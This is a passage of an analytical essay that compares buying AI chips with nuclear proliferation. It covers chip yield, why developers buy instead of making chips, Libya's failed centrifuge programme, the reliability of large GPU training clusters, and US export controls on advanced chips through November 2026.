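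The formula exaggerates the difference somewhat, because real defects tend to cluster. Some chips get several, which leaves more chips with none. A common correction is Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α at 3, the two yields become 49 per cent and 8 per cent. Designers can also sell some flawed chips as slower models by switching off the faulty part. Even so, the better factory gets about six times as many perfect chips from each wafer.

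Defect density is hard to lower because defects build up over the whole process. If a process has 500 steps and each adds 0.001 defects per square centimetre, which is less than one per wafer, the total is 0.5, the density at which almost no large processor works. For a total of 0.1, each step could add a defect to only about one wafer in seven. Memory stacks have a similar problem. If each of twelve layers has a 95 per cent chance of being sound and properly connected, only 54 per cent of the stacks work. With a 99 per cent chance for each layer, 89 per cent work.

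Engineers reduce D by processing wafers, inspecting them, tracing each kind of defect to its cause and adjusting the equipment. TSMC's research staff spent part of 2025 raising the yield of its 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production that year. They were already doing similar work on A14, a later process planned for volume production in 2028. Individual factories also work on improving their own processes. Much of what the engineers learn is tacit, so a rival can't get it by buying the same equipment. Samsung also has EUV machines from ASML, but Counterpoint Research found that it still needs a better yield on its newest process.

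Pakistan's centrifuge programme had Khan's stolen plans but still needed six years to complete the machine. An AI developer buys chips that already work and never has to learn how to lower the defect density of a production line. If tacit knowledge was the scarcest ingredient in enrichment, as Montgomery's work suggests, then a finished chip saves its buyer more work than any transfer of nuclear plans or machines did.

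### Why developers buy

The standard economic explanation of why firms buy some things and make others draws on Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that using a market has costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing a price and enforcing the contract. Organizing the work inside the firm has costs too, and the firm chooses the cheaper arrangement. Oliver Williamson later developed this into transaction cost economics, stressing investments that lose most of their value outside one relationship. Once a supplier has built a plant that suits only one customer, that customer can demand a lower price. Likewise, a supplier can demand a higher price from a customer that has designed its product around that supplier. Williamson expected firms to make the thing themselves or sign long contracts when such investments are large. Buying usually costs less if a plant can serve many customers.

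A foundry can serve many customers. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers, so if one left, the foundry's equipment could make chips for another. The customers also share the cost of developing each process. This especially benefited AI developers, because Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips made in 2022. Sales of chips for phones and personal computers had paid for much of the technology before AI became a large market. Phone chips still brought in 29 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, though their share had fallen to 21 per cent by the third quarter of 2026.

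TSMC has also removed one common reason to avoid an outside manufacturer, the risk of giving chip designs to a competitor. Since opening in 1987, it has made chips only for other companies and sold none under its own name. TSMC credits this policy with the rise of "fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factory. Nvidia is the best known of them. Most AI developers are one step further from the factory, because they buy chips from a company that hires another to make them.

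Williamson's reasoning supports buying most strongly when a dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere, but TSMC has no equal for the most advanced processors. Memory is also becoming more specific to each customer. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in August 2026 that its products, once entirely standard, were now partly or completely customized, according to Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*. On Williamson's account, this should push buyers and sellers towards longer contracts.

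Tesla and SpaceX, the AI developer that owns Colossus 2, have started a chip-making project called TeraFab. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in October 2026 that the two sides were discussing ways to cooperate and that TSMC would have to operate any shared factory, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. If the talks end on those terms, SpaceX will fund a factory that TSMC operates. This is weak evidence so far that even a very rich company trying to make its own chips still depends on TSMC, because the talks may fail and TSMC has an obvious interest in keeping the work.

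### Making, buying, renting or paying for access

The table below lists several ways a developer can get access to AI chips. With each row, the developer has less infrastructure to run and the seller has more control.

| Choice | What the developer still runs | What the seller controls |
|---|---|---|
| Make chips | A chip factory and a data centre | Factory equipment, spare parts and servicing |
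| Buy chips | A data centre | Price, delivery date and access to the next generation |
| Rent chips | Its training software and its model | The hardware itself, the rental price and whether the service continues |
| Pay for access to a finished model | Only the product it builds on the model | The model, its price and whether it stays available |

Even a developer that makes chips depends on ASML. A developer that buys chips controls the hardware after delivery but has to run a cluster. The rival view is that the burden stays with the operator because the cluster still has to be run.

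Renting chips removes the need to own even that plant. Sastry and colleagues estimated what it would cost to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, on rented chips. They assumed that training took 2 × 10^25 operations and that an Nvidia H100, which can perform 990 trillion operations a second, achieves 30 per cent of that rate during training. The run would then need about 19 million chip-hours, which ten thousand chips could supply in eleven weeks. At a long-term rental price of 5.60 dollars per chip-hour, it would cost about 100 million dollars.

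TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is about six hundred times that. The estimate leaves out staff, data and the many experiments before a final training run, and the newest models need far more computation than GPT-4 did. But older models also quickly become cheaper to match. The computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months, Egan reports, so two years later a developer could expect to match GPT-4 with about an eighth of the original amount.

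A developer that rents chips has less privacy than one that owns them. Sastry and colleagues note that a cloud company can easily see which chips a customer uses, for how many hours and how they are connected, which is enough to recognize a large training run. They discuss rules that would require cloud companies to report such runs to the government, but a developer that trains on its own chips has no cloud company that could report it.

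A customer who buys access to a finished model sends requests over the internet, while the seller keeps the model weights. The customer can't inspect the model or keep a copy, and may have to rebuild its product if the seller withdraws the model. But Egan describes distillation, in which a developer trains a comparable model on the outputs of an existing one with a fraction of the computation. A customer may get much of the benefit of somebody else's chips this way without renting any, unless the seller detects and stops it.

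### Developers that never built a chip factory

Several companies founded after 2020 have reached or approached the front rank of AI without making chips. Anthropic started in 2021, and the French company Mistral AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and xAI, which built the Colossus data centres, followed in 2023. DeepSeek's R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, Egan writes, and appeared a little more than four months later, when DeepSeek was less than two years old. None of Hymans's seventeen nuclear weapons projects could order its fissile material and go straight to the design work.

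These companies show that a chip factory isn't necessary, which is enough for this part of the argument, but they don't show that anyone with money can match them. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already owned AI chips and employed people who could use them. According to Egan, many also believe it drew on OpenAI's know-how, through distillation or informal conversations, and following a leader is cheaper than going first. Unsuccessful start-ups attract much less attention, so a list of well-known developers is weak evidence of the odds of success.

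DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem was never money but bans on shipments of advanced chips. Egan quotes him to show that computing power still matters, but the remark also bears on the industrial burden. Liang did not complain about having to organize a chip industry, and he spoke as if DeepSeek could manage the rest once it had the chips. His remark equally supports the view that the burden has turned into dependence on governments.

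ASML, the only supplier of EUV machines, invested 1.3 billion euros in Mistral AI in 2025 for a share of about 11 per cent, which valued the company at nearly 12 billion euros two years after it started. ASML wants to use AI models in its machines and research. Even with ASML as an investor, Mistral had no reason to buy an EUV machine.

### When money does not buy chips

A purchase removes the industrial burden only if the seller delivers, and in 2026 many buyers could not get all they wanted. Kwak said that August that the memory shortage would last through the end of 2030, with supply and demand better balanced afterwards. SK Hynix repeated the forecast with its October results, citing the difficulty of the most advanced processes and the time it takes to build factories, according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026). On the earnings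 call, it said it could not fully meet customers' orders in the short term, according to the Korean news story *SK하이닉스 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지 지속 전망"* (조, 2026).

SK Hynix benefits when customers expect scarcity, because they then order early and accept higher prices. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the company's quarterly revenue had just reached a record 78.3 billion dollars. TechRadar points out that memory makers need to talk up their future profits. SK Hynix's forecast that the shortage will last until 2030 therefore deserves some doubt, but there is good evidence of a shortage now. TSMC, which sells no memory, expected smartphone sales to decline in 2026 because memory was scarce and expensive.

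Processors are also in short supply. Wei said in October that the gap between demand and supply was still large. TSMC was expanding, but its customers kept raising their requests, so he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. New capacity takes time even for the most experienced manufacturer. On the same call, TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, which should begin volume production in the first half of 2028.

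In a shortage, sellers favour customers who commit early. Long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Williamson's reasoning would lead us to expect longer contracts like these as memory becomes more customized. DIGITIMES reports that TSMC needs to start working with customers at least two to three years before a project. Cloud companies have begun to approach TSMC directly about capacity, although they will get many of the chips they want through a designer such as Nvidia.

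Money still has a large influence on who gets the chips. SK Hynix expects expensive and scarce memory to reduce shipments of personal computers and smartphones in 2027, but it expects spending on AI to more than make up for the lost demand. AI buyers are in effect outbidding the makers of consumer electronics. Among AI buyers, the shortage favours those that can sign contracts several years ahead. A start-up that can't has to rent from a company that did, at whatever price that company charges.

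Scarcity also lets suppliers charge far more than their costs. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. If Nvidia's orders are typical, about two-thirds of what it pays TSMC for processors is therefore margin. Nvidia then adds its own margin, and it can charge a high price because it leads the market and customers have built their work around its software. Moving to another designer would save some of that money but take engineering time, and TSMC would probably make that designer's processors too.

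The suppliers have reasons for restraint because they depend on a few very large customers. Zavier Wong, a market analyst at the brokerage eToro, said that chipmakers would quickly feel the effects if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). A foundry that has just spent 60 billion dollars on factories needs enough orders to fill them. This gives Amazon or Google some bargaining power, but it does little for a small developer whose orders matter little to TSMC.

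Defenders of the view can fairly reply that a high price and a long wait are different from an industrial burden. A buyer that waits two or three years for chips is still much better off than one that has to spend decades developing lithography or learning to lower defect density. The shortage does create some organizational work, since the buyer has to predict its computing needs several years ahead, raise the money and sign contracts before it knows whether its models will sell. A few dozen capable people could do that work, about as many as Kemp thought could build a small centrifuge plant. But they would need far more money than the centrifuge builders, and they could not make up for a late delivery by working harder.

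## The view that the burden stays with whoever runs the chips

If a chip resembles a centrifuge, a buyer's industrial work starts only when the chips arrive, after it has predicted its needs and signed its contracts. The best nuclear evidence for this view is Libya, which received its first complete centrifuges from foreign sellers in 1997 but had enriched no uranium by the time it gave up its weapons programme in 2003.

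### What Libya bought

Libya tried from the beginning to buy what it needed. According to *Libya Nuclear Overview*, by the American non-proliferation organization NTI, it reportedly tried to buy finished weapons from China in 1970 and allegedly tried again with India in 1978. In 1973 it sought twenty calutrons, magnetic separators like those the Americans had used at Y-12, from the French company Thomson-CSF, but the French government blocked the sale. Uranium was easier to get. Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake from Niger between 1978 and 1981, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the report that completed the International Atomic Energy Agency's investigation.

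Libya never put some of its other purchases to use. In 1986 it acquired a yellowcake-processing plant, in portable modules, from a Japanese company, but it assembled only part of the plant and never operated it. In the same decade it obtained designs for a small reprocessing plant that could have recovered about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. According to Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, German companies drew the designs, and their engineers knew that the client's country was hot and dry but not who the client was. The set that reached Libya lacked the most sensitive parts, and Libya never chose a site for the plant.

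For enrichment, Libya first relied on a foreign expert, who worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge. In January 1984 A. Q. Khan, whose network had supplied Pakistan's enrichment programme, described to a senior Libyan official the ways of making fissile material and what each required, and offered to sell centrifuge technology. The official declined. According to the IAEA, he thought Libya lacked resources, technological capability and people, among other things; the IAEA does not single out money. The official evidently expected that Libya would still have a great deal of work to do after the purchase.

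Most of the evidence for this conversation comes from Libya, which gave inspectors the details only in 2007 and 2008, after members of Khan's network had revealed the early contacts. Libya could produce few documents from the period, and its officials said the others had been lost in repeated reorganizations.

Khan and Libya reached a deal by January 1991. Libya received drawings and some components for the L-1, an early centrifuge with an aluminium rotor, but no complete machine, and its officials felt they had overpaid. After the United Nations imposed an embargo in 1992, much of the remaining equipment stayed in storage in Dubai.

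Libya went back to the network in 1995 and two years later received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and parts for another 200. It did not run one successfully until October 2000. Its technicians then began to install three cascades of 9, 19 and 64 linked centrifuges, which pass the gas from one machine to the next. In April 2002 Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. According to the IAEA, none of the cascades was complete by then, although NTI reports that Libya had assembled the smallest.

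The largest order was for the L-2, a faster centrifuge with a steel rotor. Libya received two in September 2000 and ordered 5,000 more, then raised the order to 10,000. Albright and Hinderstein calculated in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the order came to about a million components, and that the finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for roughly ten weapons a year. Parts began to arrive in quantity in December 2002, but they included no rotating parts.

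In October 2003 American and Italian authorities took five containers of centrifuge components off a ship, the BBC China, on its way to Tripoli. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, visited the sites and told CNN that the enrichment programme was "all in boxes", according to a transcript the Acronym Institute reprinted as *It should not be just simply the right of every country* (2003). Some of the equipment was in boxes because Libya had dismantled it for the move in 2002, so the boxes alone don't prove that Libya couldn't use it. Stronger evidence is that Libya took three years to get one assembled L-1 centrifuge running.

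### Why the machines stayed unused

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials for a book on the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes. She attributes both failures to weak state capacity, meaning the governments' limited ability to plan, staff and supervise complex work. Dictators such as Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi weakened their own institutions to keep power in their hands, which left them few means of running a technical project. The problem was worse in Libya because Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s.

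*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes the results. Telephones, photocopiers and expensive laboratory equipment broke, and nobody knew how to fix them. Technicians left other equipment unopened because they feared that the fluctuating voltage would damage it. Sand clogged the pipes of the research reactor that Libya had bought from the Soviet Union because the staff could not filter its cooling water.

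Libya had as much trouble organizing people as equipment. It trained too few scientists and hired foreigners, many of them Egyptians. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) reports that laboratories stood empty when the programme was meant to be growing, because some staff stayed away to avoid the commute and others had taken second jobs to supplement their low pay. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) records that four Libyan students attended three months of a year-long course abroad in fluorine chemistry, which is needed to make the uranium gas that centrifuges spin.

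This explanation resembles Hymans's, but Hymans blames rulers who interfere with their scientists, whereas Braut-Hegghammer found that Saddam and Gaddafi mostly left theirs alone and had little idea how the work was going. She also thinks Iraq would most likely have had a weapon by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait, partly because Hussein Kamel had begun to buy equipment from Germany and other countries. If she is right, foreign equipment did help a state that was disorganized but still functioning.

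Several well-informed people thought Libya would have succeeded with more time. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the programme's last director both estimated that Libya had been five years from the threshold of a weapon. ElBaradei told CNN that this figure was "in the ballpark", give or take a year or two, but that any estimate was difficult. Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya could have assembled the L-2 plant in four or five years and produced significant amounts of highly enriched uranium if nobody had exposed Khan's network. Khan's associates had offered to supply a plant ready to operate, along with continuing technical help.

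In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer calls the officials' five-year estimate clearly unrealistic. She says the programme's initiatives collapsed one after another, mostly because the state was weak. The history of the L-1 supports her view. Albright and Hinderstein's forecast also depends on parts that the network had failed to supply. A South African company in the network tried to make the steel rotors for the L-2 and failed. Libya had ordered a machine workshop that might have made them instead, but it would then have been making the hardest component itself, with the staff who had taken three years to run one finished L-1.

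The missing rotors also weaken Libya as evidence for this view of chips. Nvidia's customers receive a working product, whereas smugglers sold Libya an incomplete one. Daniel Salisbury, a specialist in illicit nuclear trade, writes in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) that some of Khan's goods were so poor that he had to send replacements. The price was also unclear. The CIA believed that Khan had charged Libya 100 million dollars, but when American officials mentioned the figure, the Libyans said they had thought it was 200 million.

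Comparing Libya with Khan's other customers partly resolves this difficulty. Iran received drawings and sample machines in the late 1980s and about 500 L-1 centrifuges, many of them second-hand, in the mid-1990s. It has since developed at least ten models of its own. North Korea is thought to have received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, and ten years later an American visitor saw a plant that appeared to have about 2,000 running. Both countries bought from the same unreliable seller as Libya and did far better, which suggests much of the difference came from the buyer. But they also had more time than Libya, which stopped six years after its first delivery of complete machines, and both bought heavily from other suppliers.

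### What a chip buyer has to organize

A buyer of 100,000 Nvidia H100s needs a site with enough power to run them. Each chip can draw 700 watts, so 100,000 can draw 70 megawatts, and the whole site needs about twice that by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. Unlike Kemp's small centrifuge plant, such a site can't run on a diesel generator. It needs a large grid connection or its own power station, and the chip supplier sells neither. The largest sites keep growing, so the companies that run them have to arrange more power each time than they have handled before.

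The power supply also has to cope with sudden changes in demand. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained its Llama 3 models, reports that tens of thousands of chips can start or stop drawing power at the same moment, for instance when they all wait for data. The site's consumption then jumps or falls by tens of megawatts, which strains the grid. Technicians in Libya feared what an unstable supply would do to their equipment, while Meta also faced the risk that its equipment would make the supply unstable.

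Meta saw training speed vary by 1 to 2 per cent over the day because its chips slowed in the midday heat. Hot server rooms can also cause memory errors and faults in the links between chips, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey of the field.

The chips then have to work as one machine. No single chip can hold Llama 3's largest version, so Meta's engineers divided the work in several ways at once. They split individual tables of the model's numbers between chips, gave successive layers to different chips, cut long texts into pieces, and gave different training data to separate groups of chips. Chips that share a table exchange data constantly and usually have to sit in the same server, while groups working on different data exchange less and can be further apart. The engineers wrote software to predict the speed of each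 arrangement and modified Nvidia's communication software to suit their network.

After this tuning, Meta's chips did useful calculations for the model at 38 to 43 per cent of their theoretical top speed. An operator that arranges the work badly gets less training from the same chips, even if every one is switched on.

### Interruptions

Training normally requires all the chips to work at once. After each step they combine their results, and none can go on until the slowest has finished. If one chip fails, the whole run may stop. The operator then removes the faulty machine, loads the last saved copy of the model and resumes training.

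Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused about 78 per cent of them, and the GPUs and their memory caused most of those. Software bugs accounted for 54 and network switches and cables for 35. To see what this means for a larger cluster, we can work out how many hours of chip use passed for each interruption:

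16,384 chips × 1,296 hours / 419 ≈ 50,700 chip-hours

This is nearly six years of use for a single chip, so individual chips were quite reliable. But in a cluster of N chips, 50,700 chip-hours pass in 50,700 / N hours. If each interruption takes as much time as before, the share of time lost also grows in proportion to N. Meta lost less than 10 per cent of its training time, which gives the following upper limits on the share lost at other cluster sizes.

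| Chips | Time between interruptions | Training time lost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 hours | 0.6% |
| 16,384 (Llama 3) | 3.1 hours | 10% |
| 50,000 | 1 hour | 31% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 61% |

Later work is consistent with the last row. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate that 100,000 GPUs at current failure rates would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation for network links alone, in which the first link failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably come within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average.

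*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by engineers from Meta, Thinking Machines Labs and two other organizations, reports measurements at about this size. With the ordinary method, their clusters spent only 44 per cent of the time on useful training. The table's extrapolation from Llama 3 would give 39 per cent or a little more, which is nearly right.

The engineers then changed how training recovers from a failure. They divided the chips into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group goes offline. The others continue, and the group catches up when it returns. The stall after a failure fell from ten minutes to three, which should cut the lost time from 56 per cent to about 17 per cent. The engineers reported 80 per cent productive time, close to that estimate. At the rental price of 5.60 dollars per chip-hour that Sastry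 and colleagues used, the improvement would be worth nearly 5 million dollars a day on 100,000 chips.

Some faults are harder to handle because they don't stop the system. A chip may keep running but return wrong results, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training to it, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Other faults only slow a chip or a link, and one slow chip can hold back thousands. Slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to a study that *MCCL* cites.

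### How well operators cope

These figures come from companies that kept their clusters running. Meta's Llama 3 training was productive more than 90 per cent of the time despite the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days because software handled the rest. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports productive time of up to 97 per cent for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Over three months, the company's automated system detected about 44,000 failures, nearly 500 a day, across the clusters it covers.

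Operators have also improved quickly. Meta's training of an earlier model, OPT, on 992 GPUs was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*. That is at most 8,300 chip-hours per interruption, about a sixth of the figure for Llama 3. Newer chips may explain part of the gain, although the survey reports high error rates for both generations. *SIGMA* (2025) gives a clearer example from a cluster of roughly 2,000 newly released processors. Between March and August 2025, its operators added automatic fault detection and recovery, and the share of processors available for work rose from 86.3 to 98.3 per cent.

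Companies can also build quickly. xAI had the world's largest AI data centre within about three years of its founding. But its founder, Elon Musk, already ran large engineering companies, so xAI's speed is weak evidence of how fast a newcomer without that wealth and experience could build.

Even the best operators have trouble moving to a larger cluster. Meta had kept 16,384 chips productive for over 90 per cent of the time, but it was among the companies that got 44 per cent from the ordinary method at about 100,000. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, argue that at this size restarting can take up most of the training time. They propose giving several groups of chips copies of the same data, so that a failed group's work is not lost. In their simulations of clusters with up to 600,000 GPUs, this cut training time by 40 to 50 per cent compared with ordinary duplication. It also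 required two to three times the computation, so it would be worthwhile only for an operator already losing a great deal to failures.

### Whether a cluster is as hard to run as an enrichment plant

The operator of a large cluster, like the operator of an enrichment plant, has to keep thousands of machines working together on a reliable power supply. But the cluster operator gets much more help. Meta and ByteDance publish their methods for finding and handling faults, whereas Libya had to hide its nuclear programme from the people who could have helped it most. A chip buyer can also ask its supplier for support, hire engineers from other AI companies and use software that others have already tested.

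Mistakes also do less damage with chips than with centrifuges. A cluster that is productive only 44 per cent of the time still trains the model in a little over twice the time it would need without interruptions, while Libya's unfinished cascades produced nothing. A developer can start with a thousand chips, for which interruptions are a minor nuisance, and add more as its staff learn. Libya could also have learned gradually by starting with a small centrifuge plant, but it ordered 10,000 advanced machines when it had barely got one simple machine to run.

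The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the view. The burden does stay with the operator, and at 100,000 chips it is heavy enough that an operator can waste more than half of a very expensive purchase. At a few thousand chips, a competent team can learn to handle it in months. A developer that rents chips avoids even that work, but the cloud company then has to do it.

Libya's experience suggests that a buyer without a competent team would do much worse. The companies in these reliability studies employed experienced engineers, so we can't infer from their results how a government with plenty of money and few technicians would manage. State-backed data centres in the Gulf could be a better test, but only where the state's own staff run the chips. Where a foreign cloud company operates the site, the government has bought the operator's skill along with the hardware, much as Libya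 hoped to with its turnkey plant. The best measure of a site would be the share of time its chips spend on useful work after a year or two. The number of chips delivered would be a poor substitute, since Libya was far ahead of North Korea on orders alone, with 10,000 advanced centrifuges.

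## The view that the burden becomes dependence on suppliers' governments

The third view holds that buying chips turns the industrial burden into dependence on suppliers' governments. A developer that buys chips doesn't have to organize a chip factory, but it becomes exposed to export controls, laws that require a government licence before listed goods or services go to a foreign buyer. Skill in running the chips won't help if a government refuses the next sale. Foreign governments kept Libya from getting its French separators and the centrifuge parts aboard the BBC China. Most buyers of AI chips trade openly and legally, but they also need a government's consent.

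This exposure is supply dependence, a different kind of problem from an industrial burden. A state with a bad enrichment plant could hire better engineers or choose a simpler centrifuge, but a company that needs another country's licence can do very little except ask, wait or look for a different seller.

### Why a few firms give a few governments power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general pattern in "Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article in the journal *International Security*. Trade and financial networks tend to concentrate because each new user gains by joining the hub that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut some of them out, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their examples is SWIFT,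 the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. The United States obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funds after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

Chips look like a clearer case than banking because ASML, TSMC and Nvidia are such large hubs. But Farrell and Newman also argue that concentration gives a government power only if its law covers the hub. Of the three, only Nvidia is American, so the American government's power over AI chips depends on how far its law extends beyond its borders.

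### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American export rules. American law applies to an Nvidia processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a data centre in Malaysia, even though the processor may never enter the United States and a Dutch machine printed its finest patterns.

Nvidia has to send its design to TSMC to have a chip made. The design is American technology, and sending it abroad is itself an export, so BIS has authority over the transaction before TSMC has made anything.

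TSMC then makes the chip with equipment from several countries. ASML supplies the lithography machines, but American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects films. BIS controls the resulting chips through the foreign direct product rule. A good made abroad comes under American law if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. Every advanced foundry uses American equipment, so the rule covers nearly all advanced chips, whoever designed them.

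BIS has applied the same reasoning to model weights. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a rule that would have put the weights of some advanced models under American law because a foreign data centre had trained them on controlled chips. BIS has since dropped that rule but kept the worldwide scope of its chip rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster called that decision a major development in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

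American law still applies after the first sale. A server maker's shipment of the processor from Taiwan to Malaysia is a "reexport", and a sale from one Malaysian company to another is an "in-country transfer". Either can require a licence. A foreign product is usually exempt from these rules if American parts make up a small enough share of its value. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS has ruled out that exemption for equipment going to certain data centres that serve Chinese customers.

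TSMC complies with US export rules because it could not run its factories for long without American machines, spare parts and software. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which obliges suppliers to get a licence before they send it controlled goods. Nvidia applies for the licence, and the buyer has no part in the process beyond waiting for the decision.

Dutch and Taiwanese law also apply. ASML needs a Dutch licence to export its EUV machines and has never delivered any of them to China. In September 2023 the Dutch government extended the requirement to ASML's most advanced machines of the previous type. American law had also long covered some ASML equipment. In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over more chipmaking equipment made outside the United States, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.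 BIS exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted their own controls.

Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic high-technology goods, and in June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted customers. That September it announced limits on chip sales to South Africa in a dispute over the status of Taiwan's office there, then suspended them within days. It has also said that TSMC must keep its newest processes in Taiwan. Still, the American rules matter most to an AI developer, because the Dutch rules affect a chip buyer only through its foundry and Taiwan has rarely restricted anyone that the United States was willing to supply.

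### Four years of changing terms

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, Nvidia and others then designed chips that fell just below the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits and added licence requirements for exports to countries in the Middle East and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

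BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H200.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), compared the new rule to the Allied rationing system of the First World War. Eighteen allies could buy freely, while China, Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed countries could expect refusal. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), every other country, including India, Poland and Israel, got a national allowance of 790 million TPP, which it could raise by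 up to 100 per cent by giving the American government security commitments.

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A whole country's allowance was therefore about half of the 100,000-chip cluster that Meta and its partners described. Certain approved companies could build beyond the allowance, and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per customer didn't count toward it.

The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Days before, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took eighteen months. During that time, a company in Malaysia or Singapore could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence unless it had a Chinese parent company.

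The United States also loosened its terms for China. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 there, with a 25 per cent payment to the American government. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for such licences with case-by-case review. The seller has to certify that the United States has enough of the chips, that production for China will not take foundry capacity from American customers, and that the Chinese buyer has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

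These conditions legally put Chinese buyers behind American ones at a time when nobody could get all the chips they wanted. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that, a week after the rule appeared, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict the sales despite these limits.

The following table shows what a buyer of H200 chips faced under each set of rules.

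| Buyer | Rule of January 2025, never enforced | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in China | Licence, normally refused | Normally refused, then case by case from January 2026 | Case by case |
| Malaysian company with no Chinese customers | Licence for large orders, within a national cap | No licence | Licence |
| Indian company with no Chinese customers | Licence for large orders, within a national cap | No licence | No licence |
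| Japanese company with no Chinese customers | No licence | No licence | No licence |

The Malaysian company caused neither change. Planning, financing and building a data centre usually takes longer than either of the first two sets of rules lasted, so when the company bought land, it could not have known which rules would apply to the chips.

### The rule of November 2026

The last column comes from an interim rule that BIS released in mid-November 2026, effective on the 19th. It mainly targets rented computing. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in a neighbouring country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies.

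The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to export advanced chips to those four countries and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where the exemption covers only transactions between approved companies.

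A second part, which applies everywhere outside the United States, requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. According to the National Law Review, 758 H100s or H200s, or five racks of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, would pass that threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Computing used only to recommend products or posts to users is exempt.

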